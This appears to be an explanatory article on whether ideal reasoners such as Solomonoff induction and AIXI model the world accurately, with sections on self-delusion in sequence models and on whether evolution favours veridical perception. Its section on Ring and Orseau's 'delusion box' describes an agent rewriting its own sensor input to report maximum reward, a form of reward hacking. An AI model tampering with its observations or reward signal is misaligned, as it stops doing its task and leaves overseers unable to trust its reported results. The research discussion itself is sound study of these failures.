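Theorem provers and chess engines are a poor test of whether great computational ability makes a machine's model of the world accurate, because they have no sensors and work on a narrow kind of problem. A fairer test would be a machine that observes its surroundings, can consider any hypothesis about them and never runs out of time or memory. Nobody can build one, but mathematicians have defined such machines precisely enough to prove what they would get right and where they could fail.

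### Prediction with every possible program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every program that could have produced the observations as a hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* defines the prior probability of a sequence as the chance that a universal machine's output begins with that sequence when the machine reads fair coin flips as its program. The flips produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts and a given 20-bit program about once in a million.

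A closely related definition writes the prior as a weighted sum, or mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $x$ is a sequence of observations, $\nu$ is a hypothesis, $\nu(x)$ is the probability the hypothesis gives the sequence, and $K(\nu)$ is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Dividing $\xi(xa)$ by $\xi(x)$ gives the probability that the next observation is $a$. This is equivalent to updating every hypothesis by Bayes' rule and averaging their forecasts.

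Suppose the warehouse robot checks a loading door every morning and has only three hypotheses: the door is always open (2 bits), open on alternate days starting today (3 bits), or closed every seventh day and open otherwise (5 bits). Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 8:4:1. If the seven-day hypothesis is true, all three hypotheses correctly predict an open door on day 1. On day 2 the mixture gives "open" a probability of 9/13, and the open door then eliminates the alternating hypothesis. On day 7 the mixture gives "open" a probability of 8/9, but the door is closed, which leaves only the true hypothesis, so every later forecast is correct. The probabilities that the robot gave to wrong outcomes add up to 4/13 + 8/9, or about 1.2.

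Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a general limit on this total. If the true sequence is $\alpha$ and nothing about it is random, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - \xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})\big) \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w_\alpha} = K(\alpha) \ln 2$$

where $\alpha_{<t}$ stands for everything before time $t$. The proof is short. The mixture's probability for the whole true sequence can never fall below $w_\alpha$, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. Each bad forecast multiplies this probability by a number well below 1, so there can be only so many bad forecasts. In the door example, the weight of the true hypothesis is 1/13 of the total, and the limit is $\ln 13$, or about 2.6. When the true process is random, a similar limit applies to the expected gap between the predicted and true probabilities.

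The total error is finite even for an infinite sequence, so the forecasts must eventually become almost perfect, whatever computable process produces the observations. Changing the universal machine changes the limit on this error only by a constant.

The guarantee limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. The robot's worst forecast came on day 7, after five perfect days, and no amount of computing could have prevented it, because both remaining hypotheses predicted six open mornings. The limit can also be too large to be useful. For a building whose shortest description is a billion bits long, the limit is about 693 million. Since each forecast can add at most 1 to the total, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 22 years of a robot that makes one forecast a second, though its actual errors might be far fewer.

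The theorem also concerns predictions rather than explanations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a predictor can do well without ever identifying the true process. If two hypotheses always give the same forecasts, the mixture can keep both indefinitely. Solomonoff induction therefore guarantees something close to an accurate world model, in the sense distinguished earlier, but only for a passive observer. It doesn't guarantee that anything in the model will match the hidden state.

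### AIXI, and why neither ideal can run on a computer

A robot also acts, and its actions affect what it observes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's method to this case. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. For each possible plan, AIXI averages the rewards these programs predict, weighting each program by its current confidence in it. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. After the next observation, it updates the weights and plans again. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this procedure gives AIXI the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

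Neither method can run on a computer. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer adding up every program's contribution therefore has no general way to determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually contribute. It could still approach the mixture's probabilities from below by running more programs for longer, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way.

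Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. This is because AIXI must pick the best action, and when two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error in estimating their values can reverse the choice. They also show that an agent that accepts a result within some small margin of the best is limit computable.

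AIXI thus has more computational ability than any universal computer with finite speed and memory. If it can still fail to model its environment accurately, the cause can't be a lack of computing power.

### A prior that keeps the agent from looking

AIXI can fail in this way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, for example "always use aisle 3". They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which they call "hell". The new prior is

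$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some weight.

While the robot keeps to aisle 3, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes, so its observations never change their relative weights. The weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 99% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the robot tries aisle 4, it expects a reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, since only $\xi$, which has the remaining weight, allows any reward there. If it stays in aisle 3, it expects the value of aisle 3 under $\xi$. As long as that value is more than $\varepsilon$, staying is the only optimal action. The robot will use aisle 3 indefinitely, even if aisle 4 is twice as fast and perfectly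 safe.

Unlike the robot with a prior of zero for a blockage, the dogmatic robot could change its mind, because one trip down aisle 4 would refute its belief in hell. But it never makes the trip because it correctly calculates, given its prior, that it shouldn't.

The agent's forecasts along aisle 3 may be excellent. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier theorem that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The theorem doesn't cover actions AIXI doesn't take. An agent can therefore have a seriously inaccurate world model even though its past predictions show almost no errors, because it may be completely wrong about what would happen if it left the path it follows.

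In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. They choose a policy that gets only every third bit right and give AIXI the matching dogmatic prior. AIXI then does worse than random guessing. If the agent sees the true bits as they appear, its mixture should come to forecast them well, so its internal predictions would be right while its announced predictions were wrong. It would announce the wrong bits because of a false belief about what would happen if it announced the right ones.

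Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Requiring that the bad machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs doesn't help much. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits, and the reverse takes few extra bits if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". They also cite proofs by Laurent Orseau that AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments, so the problem is not confined to specially constructed priors.

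The result also undermines Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice of reference machine would matter little for highly capable agents. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior, and any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some version of the measure. Even when the measure is fixed, a finite table that lists AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's own score, because later rewards count for less and less. Nobody could compile such a table, but in principle a near-perfect score requires little computing when the agent acts.

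More exploration would reduce the problem. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds a separate drive to explore, and its average performance converges to the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whichever universal machine it uses. But BayesExp has to try actions that it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard of success by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best available action earns little. The ordinary Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally if it can always get back to every state and gives enough weight to the distant future. A wheeled robot in a warehouse with a stairwell doesn't meet the first condition, because it can't climb back up after a fall.

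### What computation cannot add to the evidence

Bad priors matter less when evidence is plentiful, but the amount of evidence sets a limit of its own. Suppose the robot has to decide whether a sealed crate is full or empty. It starts at 50:50 and has a cheap sensor that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each "full" reading multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "empty" reading divides them by 1.5. After ten independent readings, of which seven say "full", the odds are

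$$1.5^{\,7-3} = 1.5^4 \approx 5.06$$

to 1, a probability of about 0.84. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer that start from the same assumptions will reach the same figure, and a machine that reports 0.99 has made a mistake. To get to 99%, the robot needs twelve more "full" readings than "empty" ones, and if the crate really is full, it can expect to need about 60 readings.

Computing power can still help the robot use its evidence better. A more capable system might infer that the sensor fails mostly in cold weather, using information already in the robot's old records. It might also work out that tilting the crate would be more informative than another reading, but it would still have to tilt the crate to get that information.

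*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a general limit on how far any predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction. The paper starts Solomonoff induction from an "information vantage point", meaning that the universal machine can consult a given body of information. A rival predictor can then do better only if it contained information about the data from the start, and its advantage is at most the amount of that information.

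Some questions remain open however much evidence arrives. If a crate holds either red or blue paint of equal weight, and a robot can only lift and weigh crates, every observation is as likely with red paint as with blue. Each weighing leaves the odds unchanged, so a probability that starts at 0.5 stays there. A simplicity prior might favour red because the red world has a shorter description, but the robot would be more confident without having learned anything about the colour.

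Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study this situation from the perspective of engineers who want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. They define an agent's interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Any hidden process that produces the same interface could be the world behind it, and the agent can't tell which one is, whatever it does and however powerful it is.

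Worlds that look the same to an agent can differ in what they contain. In one world, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip at each step. In another, there are two hidden coins, and the agent sees only whether they match. Both worlds produce independent 50:50 outcomes, but the second contains hidden facts that the first lacks. Rosas and colleagues also prove that every interface has a candidate world whose state is the complete record of past actions and outcomes. This world needs an enormous memory but contains no facts beyond that record.

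Researchers want to build simulations that leave out whatever an agent could never notice. A simulation for testing a simple robot, for example, can omit quantum physics and the far side of the planet. They find a trade-off, because the simulated worlds that need the least memory can be hard for people to interpret. They also show that all candidate worlds whose states an agent could calculate from its experience in real time reduce to a single standard form, which marks the limit of what an agent can learn.

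An agent that accepts the wrong candidate predicts as well as one that accepts the right one, whatever actions it takes. If rewards are part of the outcomes, it also loses no reward through its mistake. The dogmatic AIXI, by contrast, could discover its error by acting differently, and it loses reward because it doesn't. The mistaken agent has an accurate world model and full task-relative accuracy, but it is wrong about the hidden state. If someone later gives the paint-handling robot a camera that can see inside the crates, its interface changes and the error may start to matter.

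### Mistaking an action for evidence

The arguments so far assume that the agent uses its evidence correctly, but a system can mistake something else for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, which are programs, such as language models, that learn to continue a sequence such as text.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows the prize's location, $\theta$, always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened, $a$, and what was inside, $o$, but not what the expert knew. The model is a faultless predictor of the expert. Before the choice, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there and predicts the prize with certainty.

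Now the model takes the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(o = \text{prize} \mid a = 1) = 1$$

The model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picks, although it has no new information and the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They suggest that a language model can develop the same delusion after generating a false statement, because the statement becomes part of the text from which the model infers the facts.

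The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$. An intervention sets the value of $a$ from outside and cuts its link to whatever normally causes it. The choice then carries no information about where the prize was:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(o = \text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the box opens and a frog jumps out, the model can update on the frog as usual. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." Applying the correction requires information about the causal structure, in this case that the prize's location influenced the expert's choice and not the reverse. The system can't infer this from the records of actions and outcomes alone.

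The problem doesn't arise if the model has access to the same information as the expert. It also doesn't arise in standard reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, because designers treat actions as inputs to the model and not as events to be predicted. AIXI in its usual form follows this convention. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a variant that treats actions and observations as one sequence drawn from the universal distribution, and set out to prove that failures long attributed to AIXI occur in this variant.

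A bigger model can still be wrong about the results of its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who knows from private information whether a stock will rise. A model trained on the trader's public record learns that both buying and selling lead to profit, which is true for the trader. When the model trades without that information, it predicts a profit from either action but loses money half the time. Training a larger model on more of the same records would only reinforce that pattern.

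Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about the agent's own future behaviour. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random and start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they seldom play two more. As a result, only one in three winners began with a diamond. A model that has learned from these players and imitates the winners will usually open with a heart. The odds it has learned for opening with a diamond are correct for those players but too low for the model itself, which would have gone on to play the other two diamonds.

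Both errors shrink when developers retrain the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates the delusions in the limit, and they find the expected improvement in small experiments with Decision Transformers, sequence models that choose actions to fit a requested level of reward. The experiments used simple games with made-up data, so the size of the effect in large language models remains uncertain. Retraining works because it shows the model what happens when it acts without the expert's knowledge, which the original records did not show.

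### An agent that can alter its own observations

An agent might also have a reason to corrupt its evidence. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent like AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's senses that the agent can program as it likes. If the environment sends $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d(o^e_t)$$

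where the agent chooses the function $d$. A robot that could rewrite the software of its own camera would have such a box.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they try to maximise. The reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having a working box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes a perfect reward if there is no working box. The agent will therefore use the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it will use the box once it is more than about 67% sure that the box works.

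A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to receive certain observations, can have the box produce them. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point for every correct forecast of its next observation, can have the box produce observations that are easy to predict. This agent could predict perfectly while knowing nothing about its surroundings. That possibility poses a difficulty for Poth and colleagues' view that biological intelligence is accurate prediction, unless the view specifies that the predictions must be about the world and not just about the agent's inputs.

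The reinforcement-learning agent is less cut off from the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. It may still model its surroundings accurately but have no reason to do anything useful there. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason.

Their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it prefers observations that it can't predict. It would learn nothing about the more complicated world outside from a box that replays its own program. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the agent might experiment with the box but would not use it consistently. Their argument concerns a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses actions, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

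Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent seems the most secure because it rests on a simple comparison of expected rewards. However, it assumes that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and a dogmatic agent might never find it.

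Hibbard agrees that self-delusion is a danger, but he thinks knowledge-seeking is too specialised a motive for most of the agents people will want to build. He proposes instead to define an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. The agent finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations by maximising $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the model's prior probability. It then calculates utility from the states of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their wellbeing, not his present sensations.

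A warehouse robot built on this principle would aim to get parcels onto the loading dock, as judged by its model rather than by its camera images. If it tampered with the camera, its history would include the tampering, so in a good model the tampering would explain the new images and the parcels would still be where they were. The robot would gain nothing and would lose information it needed for its work.

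Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers have to describe parcels and docks before the robot has learned its model, and hope the description will match something in that model. Hibbard accepts that this can't work in arbitrary environments, though he expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the proposal, adds that the agent must have an accurate model to begin with. Its example is a person who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

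## Does selection for success favour accurate perception?

Animals and trained neural networks come from a selection process that keeps the variants that do well and discards the rest, whereas AIXI comes from a designer's choice of prior. Variants that perceive the world accurately may tend to do well. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, find this assumption throughout the study of vision. They cite David Marr, who wrote in 1982 that visual systems evolve towards representing more objective aspects of the world, and Stephen Palmer, who wrote in a textbook that vision is useful because it is so accurate. The idea is intuitive, since an animal that mistakes a crocodile for a log is less likely to survive and reproduce.

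Studies of this question measure success as the payoff from one or more tasks, and they usually give agents a small, fixed number of percepts (the distinct internal states that their senses can produce). They therefore test how well agents solve problems, but provide little evidence about processing capacity. Accuracy here means accuracy about the present state of the environment, and much of the disagreement is over whether to judge it by a strict standard or a task-relative one.

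### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who co-wrote the paper, rejects the assumption. His interface theory of perception compares percepts to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, and having to look at their real locations would slow the user down. In Hoffman's view, natural selection similarly favours percepts that guide useful action, whether or not they resemble the world.

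Suppose an animal drinks at pools with four equally likely water levels. Level 1 is mud and level 4 is deep enough to drown in, so the benefit of drinking is 0 at those levels and 10 at levels 2 and 3. The animal has only two percepts. If they follow the order of the levels, with "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4, the average benefit is 5 for both, and the animal might as well choose at random. If they follow the benefit, with "good" for 2 and 3 and "bad" for 1 and 4, the average is 10 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and the animal can always choose well. But an animal with these more useful percepts cannot tell mud from deep water, even though these are the two levels furthest apart.

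The example works because the payoff rises and then falls. If more water were always better, percepts that tracked the payoffs would also track the water levels. Prakash and colleagues expect payoffs that rise and fall to be common, because bodies have to keep water, salt and oxygen within limits. They add that steadily rising or falling functions are a tiny minority of all mathematically possible functions. This second reason is weaker, because real payoffs are not a random sample of those functions.

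*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes how Hoffman and his collaborators also tested the theory with simulated evolution. Each agent started with an arbitrary rule that assigned percepts to amounts of a resource. The agents that received the highest payoffs from foraging were the most likely to pass on their rules, with some mixing and mutation. Over many generations, rules that grouped amounts by payoff took over, and rules that preserved the order of the amounts effectively died out. Each simulation used a single payoff function.

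### What the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem proves

The theorem compares two agents that use different strategies to choose between options they know only through their percepts. Both have the same senses, so a world state $w$ produces percept $x$ with the same probability $P(x \mid w)$ in each. Both also know the prior $P(w)$ and the payoff $f(w)$ of every state, and can calculate $P(w \mid x)$ by Bayes' rule.

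An agent with the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state for each percept, $w_x$, and picks the percept with the highest $f(w_x)$. An agent with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that might lie behind the percept,

$$F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\, P(w \mid x)$$

and picks the percept with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, whose prior probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The second food produces percept $x_1$ with probability 3/4 and $x_2$ with probability 1/4, and the other two foods do the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13 after $x_1$, and 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 after $x_2$. The Truth agent considers only the most probable food for each percept, so it takes $x_1$ for the food worth 4 and $x_2$ for the food worth 3, and picks $x_1$. But the average payoff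 is 5 for $x_1$ and 6.6 for $x_2$, because $x_2$ comes from the food worth 20 one time in five.

In the general case, call the two agents' favourite percepts $x_T$ and $x_F$. Since the Fitness-only agent picks the highest average, $F(x_T) \le F(x_F)$ always holds. Prakash and colleagues place the agents in a game where two players take turns to claim territories, and show that Fitness-only does better whenever the favourites differ, barring exact ties. In a very large population it then drives Truth to extinction. They conclude that, over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability of this outcome with $n$ percepts is at least

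$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

which is one third for 4 percepts and 98% for 101.

The inequality holds, but the proof does not establish the probability. It calculates how often the two agents favour the same percept by dividing the $n$ ways of agreeing by $n(n-1)/2$. That is the number of pairs of *different* percepts, so it leaves out the agreements. The proof also treats the two choices as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and posterior probabilities. If each percept could come from only one world state, the best guess would be certain and the two agents would always agree, however many percepts they had. The Truth agent also loses very little when percepts correspond to narrow bands of water level and the payoff changes smoothly, because the average payoff over a band is then close to the payoff at its most probable point.

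A larger difficulty is that the Fitness-only agent uses more information about the world than the Truth agent does, since it needs the probability of every state given what it perceives. Its strategy is what decision theorists call maximising expected utility. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to act on a single best guess, but no reason to have less accurate information. The contest between "low and high" and "good and bad" is different, because the percepts differ there while the rule for choosing stays the same.

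Prakash and colleagues say they let both strategies infer world states so that they could compete on equal terms. They think it is a mistake to regard perception as inference about the objective world, and they take the theorem as support for that view. According to the published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), the result depends on the assumption that perception involves such inference.

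They also answer the objection that payoffs change over time. Both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so the comparison always comes out the same way. This is correct, but the Fitness-only agent needs its knowledge of the world to cope with the change. It must calculate new averages from $P(w \mid x)$, which it could not do if it had kept only the old averages.

### One set of percepts for several goals

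The animal may also use the pools to hide from predators under water. Deeper water is better for this, so suppose the benefit of hiding is 0, 2, 8 and 10 at levels 1 to 4. Each of the two pairs of percepts is now better for a different use of the pools.

| Percepts | Average payoff for drinking | Average payoff for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| low (1, 2) and high (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 |
| good (2, 3) and bad (1, 4) | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

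Adding a second goal does not automatically make the ordered percepts better. If the animal drinks and hides equally often, and can always choose between its two percepts, it earns an average of 7.5 per decision with "good" and "bad" and 7 with "low" and "high". It does better with the ordered pair only when hiding makes up more than five ninths of its decisions.

A third percept helps more. If the animal distinguishes level 1, levels 2 and 3 together, and level 4, it can always drink safely, and it makes mistakes in hiding only when it must choose between levels 2 and 3. These percepts also follow the order of the levels. The animal needs four percepts to serve both goals fully, because no two levels give the same rewards for both drinking and hiding.

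Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of percepts that had to serve many goals at once. Their world had eleven amounts of a resource, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. They counted a perceptual system as accurate if it preserved order, meaning that a single dividing line separated all the reds from all the greens. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition, so a random starting population contained very few accurate agents, and most mutations led away from accuracy.

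Each simulation had 1,000 agents, which made 100 choices per generation. For each choice, the program picked a payoff function from a fixed set and gave it to the agent. The agent worked out whether red or green had the higher expected payoff and took a resource of that colour. It could adapt its choices to the payoff function, but it could not change its colouring. Agents then had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutation for each of the eleven colours. All the payoff functions were smooth curves with a peak somewhere in the middle, because steadily rising or falling ones would have favoured accuracy from the start.

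With a single payoff function, an accurate system was the most common in only 8% of simulations after 1,500 generations, much as in Hoffman's work. The figure rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents divided the amounts almost evenly, five on one side and six on the other.

Accurate systems could win with only two goals if the goals were different enough. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used two payoff functions and varied how much their curves overlapped. Accurate systems won about 10% of the time when the curves were nearly identical, 91% when about half their area overlapped, and 100% when only a tenth did.

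"Accurate" has a narrow meaning in these results. An agent that sees five amounts as red and six as green has preserved their order but can't tell an amount of 1 from an amount of 5. Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably perceive the world in a highly veridical way, but a single dividing line on a single scale is far too little to support that. The choice of smooth payoffs also matters, because it gave neighbouring amounts similar payoffs under every goal, which made grouping neighbours a good compromise. Berke and colleagues accept this limit, and expect no particular colouring to win if payoffs vary erratically from one amount to the next.

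A defender of interface theory could reply that perception changes with the goal. The animal might see "good" and "bad" when thirsty, and "low" and "high" when hunted. Berke and colleagues therefore make their argument conditional on perception being cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's goals and beliefs can't alter how things look. Some experiments seemed to show that they can. In one case, hills reportedly looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect vanished when experimenters gave participants a different explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the earlier participants had guessed the study's purpose. Berke and colleagues still acknowledge that impenetrability remains deeply controversial.

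### Knowing which way to adjust

Even a single goal can require ordered percepts if the animal can change its situation. Barton Anderson, a vision scientist, argued in 2015 that Hoffman had considered adaptation only over evolutionary time and had ignored the adjustments animals make during their lives. *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint by Dalla Riva, recounts the argument. An animal that has to keep some quantity within limits needs to know whether it has too much or too little. With a percept tied to the payoff, it would know that something was wrong, but not which of the two it was.

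At the pools, an animal that perceives only "bad" can't tell whether it is in mud and should move towards the middle, or in deep water and should move towards the bank. Hoffman's observation that bodies need things in moderation therefore supports the opposite of his conclusion, because when a payoff rises and then falls, the animal needs to know whether it has too little or too much.

Anderson's argument supports only a modest amount of accuracy. Three percepts, "too little", "enough" and "too much", would be enough to tell an animal which direction to move. It could even manage with two, "good" and "bad", if it moved a short way, checked whether things had improved and turned round if they had not. An animal that did this would waste time and might drown, so natural selection could still favour a sense of direction, but how strongly would depend on how harmful a wrong first move was.

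Critics have also objected to other parts of the theory. According to Berke and colleagues, Jonathan Cohen and Shimon Edelman objected in 2015 to its account of what veridical perception is, and Zygmunt Pizlo argued that it left out experimental evidence that perception is accurate. In a 2018 paper, Jansen complained that the theory does not explain how an interface could work in a new situation. This complaint has some force for any agent that adapts. If a flood leaves the pools salty, an animal that perceives only "good" and "bad" has no other information to work out the new payoffs with.

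Hoffman and Manish Singh had themselves raised the question of multiple goals in 2012. They saw "no principled reason" why the percepts most informative about payoffs should also be the most informative about the world, and they left the matter open until someone developed detailed mathematical models. In 2020, Hoffman and others published a further theorem. Dalla Riva summarises it as showing that a payoff function is very unlikely to preserve structures such as an ordering when the world has many states.

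A count makes the theorem plausible. If four water levels have four different payoffs, the payoffs can come in 24 orders, and only two of those consistently rise or fall with the water level. With eleven levels, only two of about 40 million orders do. Berke and colleagues reply that these proofs, like the simulations, consider one payoff function at a time. The count also gives jumbled payoffs the same weight as smooth ones, although pools of nearly equal depth are usually about equally good to drink from.

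### Which distinctions does selection preserve?

Dalla Riva's preprint gives the kind of mathematical model that Hoffman and Singh asked for. An encoding $p$ assigns one of $M$ percepts to each of $N$ world states. A task $f$ assigns a payoff to each state, and tasks are drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The agent must use the same encoding for every task, but it can respond to its percepts differently in each.

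The model measures how strongly the tasks distinguish two states by the average squared difference between their payoffs:

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mu}\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big]$$

The tasks separate two states if this number is above zero. At the pools, drinking alone gives $\sigma^2 = 0$ for levels 2 and 3, so an animal that only drinks loses nothing by merging them. If it drinks and hides equally often, the number for these levels is $\frac{1}{2}(0^2 + 6^2) = 18$. The other pairs of levels have values from 50 to 82, so the two tasks separate all four levels.

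An encoding's risk, $R(p)$, is the average squared error when the agent estimates each payoff as well as its percepts allow. Dalla Riva shows that the risk is a weighted sum of $\sigma^2$ over all the pairs of states that the encoding merges, with every weight positive. A merged pair therefore adds to the risk exactly when some task separates its two states. The risk is zero exactly when the encoding keeps every distinction the tasks require, a mathematical form of task-relative accuracy that Dalla Riva calls ecological veridicality.

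When both tasks are equally common, the risk at the pools is 13 with the percepts "low" and "high" and 8.5 with "good" and "bad". It falls to 2.25 with three percepts that merge only levels 2 and 3, and to zero with four. When percepts are scarce, the best encoding omits the distinctions that matter least to the tasks, which need not be the ones whose loss would most distort the representation of the world. As an animal takes on more tasks, the number of distinctions it needs can rise but cannot fall.

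A second group of theorems concerns whether evolution would find such an encoding. Dalla Riva defines an agent's expected fitness as $T(C - R(p))$, where $T$ is the number of tasks per generation and $C$ is a constant large enough to keep fitness positive. In a very large population, the average risk $\bar R$ then changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar{R} = -\frac{T\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\bar{W}} + \text{the effect of mutation}$$

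where $\bar W$ is the average fitness. Selection lowers the average risk as long as agents differ in their risk, although mutation can undo some of the gain. Under further conditions on mutation, the population settles around the best encoding that a series of viable mutations can reach, and becomes more concentrated there as mutation becomes rarer. That encoding may not be the best one overall. The definition of fitness carries much of the weight here, because it already assumes that errors in estimating payoffs reduce the number of offspring.

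Real animals may need less than this, because they have to choose well but don't always need an exact estimate of the payoff. If all four pools were always available, the animal with three percepts would drink at one of the middle levels and hide at level 4, and confusing levels 2 and 3 would never reduce its payoff. Its risk in the model would still be 2.25.

Dalla Riva's simulations show that selection can also fail to preserve distinctions that the tasks do require. Populations of 500 agents evolved for 5,000 generations with eleven states and eleven percepts, enough to tell every state apart. When the tasks separated every pair of states strongly, with a $\sigma^2$ of 1.0 for the least separated pair, about 63% of the agents ended with fully accurate encodings. When that pair's $\sigma^2$ was about 0.22, about 17% did, and with even weaker separation, almost none did. Mutation merged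 states faster than selection could remove the agents that confused them.

Yet the average risk was low in all of these populations and, if anything, highest in the most accurate one. Where the tasks barely separate two states, confusing them hardly increases an agent's risk, so a population full of agents that confuse them can perform very well. Where the tasks separate the states strongly, the few inaccurate mutants make mistakes that greatly increase their risk. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that an agent has kept every distinction its tasks require, even in a model where the ideal agent keeps them all.

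The preprint presents both sides' results as special cases, but it matches one side's results more closely than the other's. For a single task, the "good" and "bad" encoding has zero risk, as does one that distinguishes all four levels. Selection for drinking therefore does not favour the accurate encoding, and an animal limited to two percepts does better with "good" and "bad" than with "low" and "high". This reproduces the main idea of interface theory and the pattern in Hoffman's simulations, but not the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, which holds the percepts fixed and compares two rules for choosing. In Dalla Riva's model, every agent averages over the possible states, as the Fitness-only agent does.

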